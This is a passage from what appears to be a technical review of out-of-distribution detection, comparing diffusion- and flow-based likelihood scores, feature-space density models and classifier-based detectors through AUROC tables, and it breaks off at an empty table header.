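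Shoushtari and colleagues argue that an ID denoiser must have a larger average error on outliers than on ID data, which would make high uncertainty a consistent sign of OOD data. However, their proof compares two denoisers on the same data rather than one denoiser on two datasets. In the Gaussian example, the ID denoiser has a larger error on the outliers (0.3125) than a denoiser made for them (0.2), but its error on the outliers is still smaller than its error on ID data.

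Javid and colleagues show that the eigenvalues can still help where reconstruction error fails. In their example, ID points lie on two parallel sheets, and outliers lie on the plane midway between them. Only the position perpendicular to the sheets matters, so we can place the sheets at −1 and 1 and the outliers at 0.

Very strong noise hides which sheet a point came from, so the denoiser predicts a position near 0. This is almost exactly right for the outliers but wrong by 1 for every ID point, so ID points get the higher reconstruction error. With very little noise, the denoiser restores ID points correctly but moves each outlier to one of the sheets, so outliers get the higher error.

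At every noise level in between, the uncertainty is higher on average for outliers than for ID points. For noise with standard deviation 1, the denoiser predicts $\tanh(y)$ for a noisy point at position $y$, and the variance of its possible clean positions is $1 - \tanh^2(y)$. This variance is 1 at the midpoint and 0.42 at either sheet, and noisy outliers fall near the midpoint more often than noisy ID points do. A score that keeps only the largest eigenvalues reflects this difference only if the variance across the sheets is among them. The difference between outliers and ID points vanishes as the noise grows, because a point's noisy position then gives almost no information about where it came from.

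The example depends on where the outliers are. An outlier at position 3 would seem to belong to the nearer sheet, and the variance there is only 0.01, so uncertainty would not detect it. Reconstruction error would detect it easily, because the denoiser would move it from 3 to about 1. This is a reason to use both signals.

### Combining reconstruction with feature sensitivity

DUO uses a single ID-trained diffusion model. Its second signal resembles EigenScore's, but DUO measures the response at a layer inside the network instead of at the output. Later layers can weaken or cancel a useful response. Sensitivity at the output was about the same for SVHN outliers as for ID images, or lower, while sensitivity at intermediate layers was clearly higher for the outliers.

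To compute the signal, DUO adds noise to the image and shifts the result slightly forwards and backwards in 32 random directions. It records how the features at the chosen layer change, then adds up the three largest eigenvalues of these responses. The final score is

$$S(x) = \gamma z_R(x) + (1-\gamma) z_J(x)$$

where $z_R$ is the reconstruction error and $z_J$ the sensitivity, both standardized on ID images. A higher score marks an input as more suspicious.

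DUO chooses its settings without real outliers. It picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates ID images from rotated and upside-down copies, and the three noise levels at which sensitivity varies least between ID images. The copies also determine the weight $\gamma$, which ranges from 0.21 for CIFAR-10 to 0.51 for CelebA. This assumes that a layer that responds to rotation will also respond to real outliers. When Javid and colleagues instead chose the layer and noise levels with examples from another OOD dataset, average AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.920, so the rotated copies are a good but imperfect substitute.

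Sensitivity accounts for most of the detection performance. On its own, it averaged 0.856 over twelve pairs, compared with 0.704 for reconstruction error. The number of directions, the number of eigenvalues and the size of the shifts made little difference.

### Twelve pairs of datasets

Javid and colleagues compared DUO with twelve other scores, using each of four datasets in turn as ID data and the other three as OOD data. The first table gives AUROC for the older corrections and for plain diffusion likelihood, with the model behind each score in the column heading.

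| ID data | OOD data | DoSE (Glow) | Typicality (Glow) | Ensemble (Glow) | Likelihood (diffusion) | Complexity score (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.589 | 0.507 | 0.510 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.615 | 0.655 | 0.569 | 0.671 | 0.673 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.808 | 0.773 | 0.793 | 0.753 | 0.755 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.504 | 0.558 | 0.476 | 0.558 | 0.552 |
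| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.752 | 0.714 | 0.760 | 0.545 | 0.540 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.456 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.599 | 0.583 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.491 | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.460 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.520 | 0.464 | 0.530 | 0.484 | 0.466 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.777 | 0.648 | 0.782 | 0.481 | 0.469 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.911 | 0.957 | 0.978 | 0.635 | 0.625 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.904 | 0.961 | 0.974 | 0.660 | 0.653 |
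| SVHN | CelebA | 0.956 | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.636 | 0.625 |
| Average | | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.698 | 0.584 | 0.576 |

Typicality, ensembles and DoSE are on average more than 0.1 better than plain likelihood, but the difference could come from the model, the score or both. Those three scores use Glow, while the likelihood comes from a diffusion model, and the table has no result for Glow's own likelihood. Only the last two columns share a model, and there the complexity correction made no useful difference.

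The second table covers the scores designed for diffusion models, including three methods not described above. GEPC checks whether the denoiser responds consistently to transformed copies of an image, SCOPED combines the denoiser's score function with its curvature, and DiffPathV2 is a later method based on diffusion paths.

| ID data | OOD data | DDPM-OOD | LMD | SCOPED | GEPC | DiffPath | DiffPathV2 | EigenScore | DUO |
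|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 0.886 | 0.892 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.928 | 0.848 | 0.881 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.992 | 0.950 | 0.877 | 0.953 | 0.964 | 0.969 | 0.888 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.601 | 0.553 | 0.582 | 0.554 | 0.535 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.821 | 0.658 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
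| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.642 | 0.834 | 0.850 | 0.935 | 0.885 | 0.862 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.446 | 0.427 | 0.475 | 0.483 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.595 | 0.821 | 0.563 | 0.887 | 0.513 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.870 | 0.748 | 0.582 | 0.717 | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.661 | 0.839 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.780 | 0.800 | 0.866 | 0.919 | 0.969 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
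| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.972 | 0.749 | 0.780 | 0.872 | 0.941 | 0.975 | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.872 | 0.932 | 0.865 | 0.328 | 0.883 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Average | | 0.817 | 0.771 | 0.756 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.810 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

These scores also differ in the training data and features they use. DiffPath and DiffPathV2 use the same CelebA-trained model for every pair, so in nine of the twelve rows that model wasn't trained on the ID data. DDPM-OOD uses AlexNet's features.

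DUO's scores vary widely around their average. It scores at least 0.994 on all six pairs with CelebA or SVHN as ID data, but averages 0.796 on those with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID data, compared with 0.716 for EigenScore. DUO does little better than guessing on CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where DiffPath reaches 0.887.

The near-OOD results depend on which dataset is in-distribution. DUO's AUROC is 0.876 when CIFAR-10 is in-distribution and CIFAR-100 is OOD, but only 0.657 in reverse. A model trained on 100 varied classes has probably learned much of what it needs to denoise the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, which makes those images harder to detect as OOD. DUO and EigenScore are practically tied in both directions. Their AUROCs differ by 0.015 or less, and with the 500 ID and 500 OOD images used in each test, an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.017.

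Still, 0.876 is far above the roughly 0.5 to 0.75 that the earlier corrections reached on this pair without labels or pretrained features. The high scores for EigenScore and DUO come from papers that share an author, Shoushtari.

On four near-OOD pairs that also include TinyImageNet, DUO averaged 0.835, EigenScore 0.794 and DiffPath 0.754. DiffPath scored about 0.99 on TinyImageNet but about 0.5 between the two CIFAR datasets. Resizing may explain some of this difference, because only the TinyImageNet images had to be shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

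### How far the baselines can be trusted

DUO's developers ran this comparison themselves. Eight of their rows for other methods exactly match the table in *EigenScore*, so the two papers are not independent checks of those methods.

Shoushtari and colleagues reported an average of 0.869 for EigenScore, higher than the 0.838 in DUO's table, but they chose the noise levels for each pair using validation sets that contained OOD images. With the same settings for every pair, they got 0.834, close to DUO's figure. Choosing noise levels for each pair made the most difference on CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where it raised the score from 0.448 to 0.700.

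Other groups often report very different results for the same methods. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from three papers, with a dash where a paper did not run the method.

| Score | Model | Graham and colleagues | Heng and colleagues | Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Glow | 0.061 | – | – |
| Ensemble | Glow | 0.060 | – | 0.760 |
| Typicality | Glow | 0.886 | – | 0.714 |
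| DoSE | Glow | 0.964 | – | 0.752 |
| Likelihood | Diffusion | – | 0.091 | 0.545 |
| Complexity score | Diffusion | – | 0.921 | 0.540 |
| DDPM-OOD | Diffusion | 0.979 | 0.390 | 0.944 |
| LMD | Diffusion | – | 0.992 | 0.821 |
| DiffPath, CelebA model | Diffusion | – | 0.910 | 0.729 |

Graham and colleagues ran all their older scores on the same kind of Glow model, so theirs is the fairer test of those corrections. Typicality and DoSE gave large benefits, but the ensemble gave none. Morningstar and colleagues had found much the same on this pair. In DUO's table, however, the ensemble slightly beats both typicality and DoSE.

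The diffusion likelihoods are also hard to reconcile. Heng and colleagues measured 0.091 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.990 with the datasets swapped, which is the usual asymmetry. Javid and colleagues list 0.545 and 0.635. Their complexity scores stay within 0.02 of the likelihood on every pair, whereas the same correction raised Heng's 0.091 to 0.921 and lowered the 0.990 to 0.080. Perhaps the file size had too little weight to affect the score. The averages of 0.584 and 0.576 are therefore weak evidence about either method.

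Heng's rerun of DDPM-OOD scored 0.390, far below the original 0.979 but close to the 0.402 that Graham and colleagues got from pixel error alone, so the rerun may have lost the benefit of the perceptual distance. Some of DUO's lead over older methods may also come from weak reruns. Its lead over EigenScore is better supported, because the fixed-setting results from both papers agree.

### Running times

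Diffusion-based scores need many passes through a large network. Javid and colleagues timed six methods on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, scoring one image at a time.

| Method | Network evaluations per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 |

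At this speed, LMD would need 53 hours to score the 1,000 test images for one pair. The DDPM-OOD entry is for a reduced version, since the full method uses 100 reconstructions and takes 5,050 evaluations. Graham and colleagues found that using 25 reconstructions (1,225 evaluations) lowered AUROC by only 0.006 on average. They consider their method suitable for medical scans, where a delay of minutes may be acceptable, but less suitable for self-driving cars.

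DUO uses five evaluations for reconstruction and 192 to measure sensitivity (two for each of 32 directions at three noise levels). It needs about twenty times as many evaluations as DiffPath but is just as fast, because it can run them in parallel, while each of DiffPath's ten steps depends on the one before. Running them in parallel would help less on a smaller processor or with large batches, where total computation matters more.

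## Estimating density on learned features

Most of the image corrections above start from a model of pixels, but some also depend on features from a pretrained network. DDPM-OOD needs AlexNet's perceptual distance to detect house numbers, and SPEM's detection performance comes almost entirely from its pretrained features. A more direct approach is to fit the density model to the features. An encoder turns each image $x$ into a feature vector $z$, and the detector thresholds $p(z)$ instead of $p(x)$.

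### How flows predict pixels from their neighbours

In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson examined what the coupling layers of a flow learn from pixels. If $u$ is the part of the image that a layer leaves unchanged and $v$ is the rest, the layer replaces $v$ with

$$v' = \big(v + t(u)\big) \odot e^{s(u)}$$

A neural network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$. The layer adds the sum of the entries of $s(u)$ to the log-likelihood, so training favours large scales. But a large scale also multiplies what remains of $v$ after the shift, which moves the latent vector away from the centre of the Gaussian and lowers its density. A large scale therefore raises the likelihood overall only where $-t(u)$ is close to $v$. As a result, an image gets a high likelihood when the layers can accurately predict the pixels they change from the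 pixels they leave unchanged.

For example, a layer might change half of the 784 pixels in a greyscale image. If its prediction errors are half as large for digits as for clothes, the layer can double the scale for digits without spreading the results more widely. This adds one bit per changed pixel, or 392 bits for the image.

Flows usually split the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each changed pixel has unchanged neighbours on all sides. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in any photograph or drawing. A flow trained on FashionMNIST could predict the pixels of MNIST digits well, and its scales were largest in backgrounds and other areas of a single colour. This gives a mechanism for the higher likelihoods that Serrà and colleagues measured on simple images.

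Kirichenko and colleagues found a second mechanism. They trained a three-layer flow only on images of clothes, with each layer predicting one half of the image, top or bottom, from the other. The first layer predicted poorly, but the next two were almost perfect, even on digits. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. Without that information, a network trained only on clothes couldn't predict the top of a digit from its bottom.

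The group restricted these shortcuts by narrowing the network that computes $s$ and $t$, so that it could no longer copy its input. This helped with FashionMNIST images, which then got higher likelihoods than MNIST digits. With CelebA as ID data, however, SVHN images still got slightly higher likelihoods than CelebA images.

### Flows trained on image embeddings

The group then passed the images through EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and trained flows on the resulting 1,792-dimensional embeddings instead of pixels. The table compares AUROC for flows trained on pixels and on embeddings.

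| ID data | OOD data | Pixels | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

The embeddings have more than half as many dimensions as the images, so the reduction in dimensions alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The reversal disappears on every pair, but detection remains fairly weak for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Kim and Yoon's similarity score, computed from another ImageNet classifier, reached 0.995 on that pair. The two classifiers differ, but the comparison suggests the flow missed information in the features.

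Flows on features can also work at a larger scale. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, trained a small flow on a pretrained classifier's features for one pass through the data. It reached an AUROC of 0.982 in distinguishing ImageNet from Textures, which they report as 7.8 percentage points above the previous best. This is a far-OOD task, the kind on which they describe their results as particularly strong.

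### A density read from a classifier

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, obtained a density over images from the classifier itself. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) treats the exponential of each logit as an unnormalized joint probability of the image and that class. Summing over the classes gives

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

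The log-density is the negative of Liu and colleagues' energy score at $T = 1$, minus $\log Z$. The constant $Z$ is too hard to compute, but it is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

The usual classification loss doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits, so JEM adds a second training objective, based on the identity $\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$. The usual loss trains the first term. For the second, each training step raises the density of real images and lowers that of images the model generates. Generating an image takes 20 small, noisy steps towards higher density, starting from noise or an earlier sample.

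The table gives AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10. The ordinary classifier is a Wide ResNet, the architecture on which JEM is based.

| Score | Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-density | Glow | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Log-density | JEM | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Size of the density's gradient | JEM | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Maximum softmax probability | JEM | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
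| Maximum softmax probability | Ordinary classifier | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

JEM's density no longer ranks SVHN house numbers above CIFAR-10 images. Class labels alone don't explain this, because a Glow model given them had an AUROC of only 0.07 on SVHN. But JEM's softmax probability detects outliers better than its density does on all three datasets. Density training seems more useful for improving the softmax score on faces, where AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.79, than for providing a separate score.

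The gradient score flags images around which the log-density changes quickly. Grathwohl and colleagues reason that a point with high density but little probability around it should have a steep gradient, but the log-density can be flat at such a point. For example, a high-dimensional standard Gaussian has zero gradient at the origin, where samples almost never fall, so the score would rank the origin as the most ordinary point. The gradient score worked better than density for JEM, but for Glow it reached 0.95 on SVHN and only 0.29 on CelebA.

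JEM's density was also still somewhat biased towards simple images. Within each class, the generated images with the highest density showed a centred object on a white background. For detecting images with every pixel set to zero, JEM's density had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.99 for the ordinary classifier's softmax probability.

Joint training reduced classification accuracy from 95.8% to 92.9%, although part of this drop came from removing batch normalization. Training also diverged regularly, and the group had to restart it with lower learning rates or stronger regularization.

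### A diffusion model on classifier features

A separate density model avoids this instability because it leaves the classifier unchanged. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took ResNet-18 classifiers trained on the ID classes and fitted a diffusion model to their 512-number feature vectors. As in DiffPath, each input follows a deterministic path from its starting point $z_0$ to an endpoint $z_T$ that should look like Gaussian noise. The log-likelihood is

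$$\log p_0(z_0) = \log p_T(z_T) + \int_0^T \nabla \cdot f(z_t, t)\,dt$$

where $f$ is the velocity along the path. The integral plays the same part as the volume term of a flow. One score uses the whole sum, and another uses only the Gaussian density at the endpoint.

A third score uses the classifier's five most probable classes. Given each class in turn, the diffusion model predicts the noise in a very noisy copy of the features. The score is the largest softmax value of the five negated prediction errors.

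The table compares these scores with simpler ones on the same features, using datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The Gaussian treats the 512 features as independent. The last row gives the best result among six established detectors, including nearest neighbours, that use the classifier's outputs or features.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet-200, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, far |
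|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood | 0.873 | 0.762 | 0.522 | 0.917 | 0.794 | 0.638 |
| Endpoint likelihood | 0.894 | 0.759 | 0.591 | 0.925 | 0.781 | 0.711 |
| Class-conditioned error | 0.877 | 0.795 | 0.809 | 0.904 | 0.768 | 0.857 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.754 | 0.672 | 0.772 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.802 | 0.816 | 0.930 | 0.824 | 0.932 |
| Best established detector | 0.906 | 0.811 | 0.837 | 0.935 | 0.829 | 0.939 |

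On CIFAR-10, the endpoint likelihood scores 0.894 for near-OOD data, close to the 0.906 of nearest neighbours and much better than pixel likelihoods do on similar tasks. On ImageNet-200 it falls to 0.591, while the best established detector, which uses the maximum softmax probability after dividing the logits by a fitted constant, reaches 0.837.

Järve and colleagues prove that density is the optimal score if outliers are uniformly distributed. They suggest that their diffusion model did poorly on ImageNet-200 because it was too small or undertrained for 200 classes. The single Gaussian beats both likelihoods there with the same features, which supports this explanation. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model beats the Gaussian by a wide margin, so a better density model can help a lot when it fits well.

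The class-conditioned error still performs well on ImageNet-200, but it may not measure density. If the errors approximated $-\log p(z \mid c)$ for each class $c$, the softmax would turn them into class probabilities, as in Bayes' theorem with equally common classes. The overall density $p(z)$ would cancel, and the score would measure how clearly one class fits better than the others, which is close to what the maximum softmax probability measures.

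### Combining several encoders

A detector with one encoder can detect only changes that affect that encoder's features. EncMin2L, from Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, therefore combines three: CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and a ResNet-50 classifier. Each encoder has two diffusion models, one for its raw features and one for features rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The six models produce a single score in four steps:

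1. Convert each log-likelihood into a p-value, the share of held-out ID images with a lower one.
2. For each encoder, take the smaller of its two p-values.
3. Convert this minimum back into a p-value by comparing it with the minimums of held-out ID images. The smaller of two independent p-values averages 1/3 on ID data instead of 1/2, so without this step it would look too suspicious.
4. Take the smallest of the three results, and flag the image if it falls below a threshold that 5% of held-out ID images also fail.

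This is Tippett's minimum p-value test. It depends only on the smallest p-value, whereas Fisher's method adds up evidence from all the tests. Suppose three independent encoders give p-values of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.8. At the 5% level, Tippett's test flags the image because 0.01 is below its threshold of about 0.017 for three tests, but Fisher's method does not. If all three p-values are 0.05, only Fisher's method flags the image. Tippett's test suits encoders that each detect a different kind of change.

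Bhuyan proves that, at any fixed threshold, the combination flags at least as many outliers as the best single encoder, but it also raises more false alarms. Three independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 would flag 14% of ID images, so the combination needs a lower threshold to match a single encoder's false-alarm rate, and the guarantee doesn't cover comparisons at equal rates. In the results below, the combination does worse than the best single encoder on each of the first three tests.

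The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of damage. For the single-encoder density scores, the table reports results with normalized features for CLIP and ResNet-50 and raw features for DINOv2. The nearest-neighbour scores use the same three encoders with $k = 50$.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
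| CLIP, density | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 | 1.000 |
| DINOv2, density | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-50, density | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 | 0.999 |
| EncMin2L | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 | 0.999 |
| CLIP, nearest neighbours | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbours | 0.970 | 0.775 | 0.936 | 0.990 |

EncMin2L is the only one of these detectors to score at least 0.94 on all four tests. The Textures result does little to distinguish it, because almost every detector in the table scores near 1 on that test.

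The nearest-neighbour rows are an important control. Nearest-neighbour distance on DINOv2 features alone beats the six-model system on SVHN and CIFAR-100, but loses clearly on corrupted images. Excluding Textures, and taking each encoder separately, nearest-neighbour distance beats the density model in seven of nine comparisons.

The largest difference is on corrupted images with DINOv2, where nearest neighbours reach 0.867 and density reaches 0.569. Bhuyan attributes DINOv2's weakness on these images to features that barely change when an image is damaged. But both methods use the same features, so the features must retain information about the damage that the diffusion model does not use.

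The system's high score on corrupted images depends on ResNet-50. Without that encoder, AUROC on these images falls from 0.961 to 0.834, while the scores on SVHN and CIFAR-100 rise slightly. The advantage over DINOv2's nearest neighbours could therefore come from using several encoders rather than from density models. Applying the minimum rule to the three encoders' nearest-neighbour scores would test this, but Bhuyan reports those scores only for individual encoders.

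EncMin2L also does worse when CIFAR-100 is the ID data. It scores 0.892 on CIFAR-10 and 0.806 on SVHN, compared with 0.930 and 0.881 for nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features.

### How much the features contribute

Two studies separate the effect of the features from that of the density model more systematically by running the same detectors on many encoders. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) used the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset as ID data. It compared a diffusion model's likelihood with nearest neighbours and with the residual score, which measures the part of a feature vector outside the main directions of variation in the training features. The table gives average AUROC over four OOD datasets for five of the study's encoders.

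| Encoder | Trained with labels | Nearest neighbours | Residual | Diffusion likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | No | 0.666 | 0.655 | 0.638 |
| DINO | No | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.872 |
| DINOv2 | No | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.932 |
| ResNet-50d | Yes | 0.897 | 0.867 | 0.832 |
| Vision transformer | Yes | 0.925 | 0.927 | 0.952 |

With the diffusion likelihood, changing the encoder moves AUROC by as much as 0.314, while changing the detector on a given encoder moves it by at most 0.065. The encoder also mattered more than the detector in a medical test of detecting tumours after training only on tissue without them. All three detectors scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on features from an encoder trained on tissue images, but about 0.61 on features from DINO, which learned from ordinary photographs.

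The density model does help on the vision transformer, where it beats nearest neighbours by 0.027 and lowers FPR95 from 39% to 23%. A version that also uses the classifier's predicted class reaches 0.964, about the same as the best label-based detector (0.962).

These results also show that a diffusion model can handle far more than 200 classes. The likelihood did worse than nearest neighbours on all three convolutional encoders, and Järve's ResNet-18 is also convolutional. Ding and colleagues suggest that such encoders' longer feature vectors are harder to model. That can't explain the failure on Järve's ResNet-18, which produces 512 features, fewer than the vision transformer's 768. Ding and colleagues also note that convolutional networks produce asymmetrical features because they commonly set negative values to zero. This could affect ResNet-18 as well.

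The other study asks whether a complex density model is needed at all. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, fitted a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They compared its Mahalanobis distance with ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the same features and computes

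$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert \nabla \log p(z) \rVert^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2 \log p(z)\big)}$$

For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, this ratio is $\lVert z \rVert^2/d$, which is close to 1 for typical samples. ReSCOPED flags inputs whose ratio is unusual for ID data, so it is a typicality test on features. Neither detector uses labels. The table gives AUROC for three encoder sizes. The ImageNet-200 columns show averages over two near-OOD datasets.

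| DINOv3 encoder | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Gaussian | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, ReSCOPED | ImageNet-200, Gaussian | ImageNet-200, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| Base | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| Large | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.887 | 0.882 |

On ImageNet-200, the difference between the detectors shrinks from 0.093 with the small encoder to 0.005 with the large one. The Gaussian's 0.887 exceeds the 0.837 of the best detector in Järve's comparison, which used the same two OOD datasets but a much smaller encoder. But on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the Gaussian's AUROC falls from 0.997 with the small encoder to 0.983 with the large one.

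Barkley and colleagues found a similar pattern for text. With the smallest of three Qwen3 language models, the Gaussian scored 0.939 and ReSCOPED 0.764 at separating film reviews from other text. With the largest, which has 4 billion parameters, the Gaussian scored 0.951 and ReSCOPED 0.949.

Most of the improvement over pixel likelihoods therefore seems to come from the features. A density model still has to fit them reasonably well, as the ImageNet-200 failure shows, but with a strong encoder, a complex model rarely does much better than a Gaussian or nearest neighbours.

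### Whether these detectors are still generative

JEM learns from labels, but it is clearly generative, since it defines a density over images and can generate them. The other detectors are harder to classify. Järve's diffusion model is generative, but its inputs are a classifier's features. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis score uses the same kind of input, and researchers usually count it as discriminative. The two differ mainly in how flexible a density they fit. Detectors built on DINOv2 or DINOv3 don't involve a classifier, because these encoders learn without labels.

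A density model fitted to feature vectors estimates a density over features, not over images. Many different images can have nearly the same feature vector, and no density model fitted to those vectors can tell such images apart. The choice of encoder therefore determines which differences the detector can pick up. An encoder whose features barely change with blur may suit a detector for unfamiliar animals, but not one for faulty cameras.

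## How corrected generative detectors compare with discriminative ones

Few experiments test corrected generative detectors alongside discriminative ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares 40 methods on a widely used benchmark, but none in its main results scores images by a likelihood over pixels. Comparing the two kinds of detector therefore requires combining results from several papers, whose detectors differ in training data and tuning as well as in how they score images.

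### Classifier-based detectors on OpenOOD

For each ID dataset, OpenOOD has a near-OOD and a far-OOD group. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far-OOD sets are MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 classifier three times on each of the smaller ID datasets and used a publicly available ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, the full ImageNet dataset. The table gives the average AUROC for each group. Only outlier exposure, in the last row, trains on outliers.

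| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.909 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 | 0.619 | 0.747 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
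| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.932 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.883 | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.890 | – | – |

No detector is best on every benchmark. Nearest-neighbour detection does better than the softmax score on CIFAR-10 but worse on near-OOD data for both versions of ImageNet. ASH, which removes most of a network's activations and rescales the rest, has the highest far-OOD score on ImageNet-1K (0.957) but reaches only 0.753 on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10.

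Changing how the classifier is trained can improve detection even when the training uses no outliers. LogitNorm, which keeps the length of the logit vector constant during training, scored 0.923 on near-OOD and 0.967 on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10. On near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, however, it scored 0.746, below the softmax score's 0.760. Training with AugMix, a data augmentation method, raised ASH's score on the same data from 0.782 to 0.822.

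Outlier exposure helped most on near-OOD data for the two CIFAR datasets. The training outliers for these tests come from 597 ImageNet classes, none of which appears in the test sets. But TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets, also consists of ImageNet photographs, so the training outliers resemble many of the test outliers in style. On far-OOD data, outlier exposure did worse than LogitNorm for CIFAR-10 and worse than the plain softmax score for ImageNet-200.

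OpenGAN is the closest method in the benchmark to a generative detector. It trains a generative adversarial network on classifier features and uses the output of the discriminator, the part that learns to tell real features from generated ones, as the score. It scored 0.537 on near-OOD and 0.546 on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10. Since the discriminator doesn't compute a likelihood, this failure provides little evidence about the corrections to likelihood.

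Newer results come mainly from larger pretrained encoders. In 2026, Barkley and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to DINOv3 features and reached 0.887 on ImageNet-200's near-OOD data, compared with 0.848 for outlier exposure.

### Classifiers and pixel-space detectors on the same datasets

In their survey, Yang and colleagues judged that the performance of generative models "can often lag behind the classification-based approaches" and that such models can be very hard to train. They gave no figures comparing performance, and most diffusion-based detectors are newer than the survey.

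Bhuyan lists results for several of these newer detectors next to three scores from a ResNet-50 classifier trained on the ID data. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as ID data. A dash marks a missing result. The two-threshold test is Kamkari and colleagues' combination of likelihood and local intrinsic dimension, computed with a diffusion model.

| Score | Source of the score | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Textures | CelebA |
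|---|---|---|---|---|---|
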